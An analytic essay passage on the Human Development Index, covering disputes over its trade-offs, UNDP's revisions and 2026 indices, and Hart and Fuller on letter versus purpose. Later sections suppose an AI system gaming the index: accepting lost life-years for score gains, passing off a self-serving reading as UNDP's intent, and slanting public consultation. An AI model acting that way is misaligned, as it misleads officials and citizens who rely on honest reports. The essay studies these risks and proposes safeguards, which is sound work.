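In *What the New Human Development Index tells us about Africa*, Francisco Rodriguez (2010), UNDP's head of research, replied that these numbers do not put a value on anyone's life. He wrote that the HDI is an index of capabilities, not a measure of everything a society values. The exchange rates show how much income and health each contribute to capabilities, and in a rich country an extra dollar contributes so little that it takes thousands of dollars to match a year of life. He added that people should judge a method by its principles, not by which countries it makes look bad.

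Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, answered that UNDP could hardly call the trade-offs irrelevant when it had adopted the geometric mean to change them. His argument is the more convincing one on Zimbabwe. Lowering a goalpost by $63 made a year of life worth seven times as much in the index, although what a dollar or a year of life did for Zimbabweans had not changed. Rodriguez's defence is more convincing for the present formula and for countries further from the floor. A year of life is now worth about $340 in Benin, or 9% of income, and about $5,200, or 10%, in a country with an income of $50,000 and a life expectancy of 80.

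Some critics would not accept equal percentages either. The economist Sudhir Anand holds that an extra year of life should count the same in a rich country as in a poor one, according to *The Value of a Life-Year and the Intuition of Universality*. The arithmetic mean met that standard in one sense, since a year added the same number of points to every country's HDI. Ravallion proposed a different formula, the Chakravarty index, which also avoids perfect substitution. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* finds that it has more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but produces less sensible rankings. People can therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same revision, depending on whether they judge a formula by its trade-offs or its rankings.

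UNDP prepared the revision carefully, with an internal review of twenty years of criticism. But Ravallion notes that the Human Development Reports had never explicitly discussed the exchange rates built into the index. An outsider had to calculate them after publication.

### Consultation, and adding instead of altering

UNDP now consults more widely, through steps that Hsu and colleagues list in their presentation to the UN Statistical Commission's members. National statistical offices receive the calendar and the sources of the key indicators in advance, and take any discrepancy to the organisation that supplied the data. UNDP reports periodically to the Commission, holds regional and thematic consultations, and has a Statistical Advisory Panel.

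These steps should catch many technical mistakes. But they mostly involve statisticians and other specialists, so a parent with views on how much the company of other children matters has no obvious way to take part. Governments rightly have no veto either, since it would let them assess their own performance. Some threatened to boycott the first report because they disliked being assessed by the UN, and UNDP has defended the report's independence ever since.

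In 2026 UNDP published two new indices alongside the HDI and did not change the HDI's structure. The Nature Relationship Index combines six indicators of whether nature is accessible, respected and protected. Finland ranks first with 0.803, Benin second, and India 136th of 152 with 0.471, according to ABP Live's *Nature Relationship Index* (2026). The Planetary Hazards Index measures exposure to extreme heat and humidity, drought, extreme rainfall, flooding, tropical cyclones and wildfires, as NDTV Profit's *Human Development Stalls At Historic Low As Poorest Nations Fall Further Behind* (2026) reports. UNDP wants governments to use the HDI and the nature index together, according to ABC Color's *El desarrollo humano mundial no alcanzará un nivel 'muy alto' hasta 2060* (2026).

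In Anthroecology's *A new way to measure progress*, one of the scientists behind the nature index traces it to 2019, when the director of UNDP's report office asked him to review a draft. The proposal appeared in the journal *Nature* in 2025.

Suppose UNDP had instead made nature a fourth dimension of the HDI, with the same weight as the others. India's score would be

(0.700³ × 0.471)^(1/4) = 0.634

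and India would have dropped back to "medium" in the edition that first called it "high". With a separate index, UNDP did not have to decide how much access to a forest is worth in years of life, and the old series continued unbroken. The drawback is that governments can ignore a separate index. UNDP already publishes a version of the HDI that it marks down for carbon emissions and use of materials, which lowers the world's score by 10.1%, but the unadjusted HDI still determines which category a country belongs to.

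Adding a separate index works for something the HDI always left out, but it helps much less when an existing indicator changes its meaning. If UNDP published a separate index of learning, the HDI would still rise when a government filled its classrooms with pupils who learn nothing.

### Vehicles in the park

Lawyers have long argued about whether to follow the words of a rule or its purpose. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. For these, a judge has to consider what the rule ought to achieve. Hart called the clear cases the core of a word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. He thought that without a settled core there would be no rule to apply.

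Lon Fuller replied in the same volume of the *Harvard Law Review*. Suppose, he wrote, that some local patriots want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is as clearly a vehicle as a car is, yet it is doubtful that the rule should keep it out. Fuller's other example is a rule against sleeping in a railway station. A passenger whose train is late nods off upright on a bench at three in the morning. Another man has settled down with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. Only the passenger has literally broken the rule, but most people would say it was meant to stop people like the other man.

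In Hart's terms, a girl who attends school two mornings a week is in the penumbra of "enrolled". A classroom full of registered pupils who learn nothing is more like Fuller's truck, because the word clearly applies. A better definition of enrolment would not help, and we can see that something is wrong only by considering why enrolment is measured.

But somebody has to say what the purpose is. In 1892 the US Supreme Court considered a law against bringing in foreigners under contract to do labour or service "of any kind". The law listed exceptions, including actors and singers, but not clergymen. A New York church had hired an English clergyman. The court admitted that the letter of the law covered this but decided that Congress had meant only manual labour. Antonin Scalia, later a justice on the court, treated the case as a warning that judges who look for a law's spirit tend to find their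 own preferences.

### The letter for scores, the purpose for decisions

The same worry supports a literal reading of the HDI. Outsiders can check a score by recalculating it, but they can't check a judgement about the index's purpose that way. A fixed formula also keeps the years comparable. In UNDP's 2010 worked example, China scored 0.663. The same four figures give 0.671 under today's formula and goalposts, leaving aside the change in the base year for prices. The change in method alone therefore raises the score by more than the world gained in a year and a half at its pre-2020 pace.

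A fixed formula also protects the index from people who would gain by reinterpreting it. A company that sells AI tutors would want lessons at home to count as schooling, as would a minister who had just closed some schools. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer argued that rules distribute power as well as producing good or bad answers. An official who may set a rule aside whenever its purpose requires can also do so when she is mistaken or lying about that purpose.

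However, a fixed formula can come to reward harm. An AI system that was told to raise Zimbabwe's HDI in 2010 and read the formula literally would have accepted the loss of a year of life in exchange for 52 cents. Rodriguez's defence that the HDI does not measure everything a society values is a reason not to give it to such a system as a goal. Keeping the formula also does not preserve the index's meaning. If UNDP had kept literacy for consistency, its education index would have become less informative every year.

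Much of this conflict goes away if calculating a score and choosing a policy follow different rules. UNDP can revise the HDI every year, so it loses little by applying the current text exactly until the next edition. A ministry's AI system could do lasting damage before then, so it should refuse any plan that raises the score by defeating the index's purpose. Refusing such plans is much harder to abuse than awarding points under an unapproved reading, because a refusal never raises the ministry's score.

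Under this arrangement, AI tutors that taught the same material in half the time would cut a mid-ranking country's HDI from 0.74 to 0.59. A ministry judged by its score would not want them unless it could first persuade someone to approve a new reading of the index.

### Convenient readings

An AI system that proposes a new reading could choose one that suits its employer and present it as what UNDP always meant, because UNDP's wording is loose enough to allow this. Suppose a ministry's system points out that the technical notes call the dimension "access to knowledge", and that every phone in the country now has a free tutor on it. It concludes that access is complete and sets the education index to 1. The country's HDI then rises from 0.740 to 0.862, which is "very high", although nobody has learned anything new. This is harder to catch than a forged register because the quotation is accurate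 and the argument is not absurd.

Rodriguez's advice to judge a method by its principles suggests one safeguard. The system and the panel that reviews its work could settle on a reading before either sees any country's score under it. Researchers could also give the system the same case twice, once as adviser to a country that would gain from a new reading and once as adviser to one that would lose. If the system's reading changes depending on which country it advises, it is acting as an advocate.

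But hiding the results permanently would be a mistake. UNDP had sound principles for the geometric mean, and the 51-cent year was discovered only because Ravallion worked out what they implied. The panel should therefore commit to a reading first, then publish every consequence it can calculate and give critics time to find the rest before the reading takes effect.

### Shaping the people who approve

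A system could also change what people think of its proposal without changing the proposal itself. Armstrong worried that a capable system could pick the question that leads to the answer that suits its goal. By the time a country debates what schooling means, the same few AI models may be teaching its children, summarising its news and helping parents respond to the consultation.

This influence need not be deliberate. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had an AI writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. They argued for that side more often, and their own opinions in a later survey had moved the same way. If a consultation received thousands of letters written with one assistant, the people running it could mistake the assistant's slant for public opinion.

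Officials could measure some of the influence that the system's briefing has on parents. They might choose 100 parents at random, give half the system's briefing and the other half a briefing by people who oppose the proposal, and let each group discuss it. If 80% of the first group and 50% of the second approve, the briefing accounts for a large part of the support. With groups this small, the 30-point gap could be off by about 18 points either way, so a real decision would need more parents.

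Slow changes are harder to handle. Sen observed that people in lasting hardship often come to expect little and say they are content, which is one reason he did not want to measure development by satisfaction. A generation taught at home by machines might sincerely report that the company of other children does not matter. They could be right, having tried a life their parents had not, or they could be missing something they never learned to want. A vote would not show which is true. Evidence on how they manage friendships, work and disagreement as adults would help, but it would take decades to collect.

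### Versions, parallel series and independent offices

Several remedies already exist, and they protect against different things. The easiest is to number each version of a definition and publish the reasons for it, as programmers do with software. UNDP comes close to this by listing past versions, and it recalculates earlier years whenever the method changes. But it admits it has trouble persuading readers not to compare figures from different reports. Careful readers can see from a version number that something has changed, but numbering versions doesn't prevent a bad change.

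Publishing the old and new series side by side is better than chain-linking them, because it shows how much of a country's rise is due to the new reading. Chain-linking joins the two series and makes the break harder to see. In 2010 UNDP plotted every country's score under the old method against its score under the new one. It also applied the new formula to the old indicators to study longer trends. But an old series can continue only while someone collects the data, and rich countries had already stopped measuring literacy. If schools stopped keeping registers, the data on years of schooling would end just when people most needed it for comparison.

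Neither remedy helps if a government controls the figures. After Argentina's government took over its statistics office in 2007, official inflation stayed near 10% while private economists estimated more than 20%. Legal independence makes this harder, but statisticians who exercise it can face prosecution. Andreas Georgiou, who ran Greece's statistics office, reported a larger budget deficit for 2009 than the government had, and the EU's statisticians accepted his figure. In 2017 a Greek court convicted him of breach of duty because he had not put the figure to a vote of his board.

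The size of a deficit is an empirical question, so a board should not vote on it. How much a year among other children should count against a year's worth of learning is a question of value, which statisticians have no special authority to answer. A sensible division of the work would have the AI system propose readings and calculate what follows from them, an independent office check the data and calculations, and people from the countries concerned decide the questions of value. The office would need to use a different AI model from the ministry's, or none, because two bodies that rely on the same model could make the same mistake.

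Even a careful panel will sometimes approve a bad reading, so its decisions should be reversible. UNDP removed the cap on income in 2010 because too many countries had reached it, then introduced a higher one in 2014. That reversal required little more than recalculating some tables. A country that had closed its schools because of a new reading would find the decision much harder to undo.
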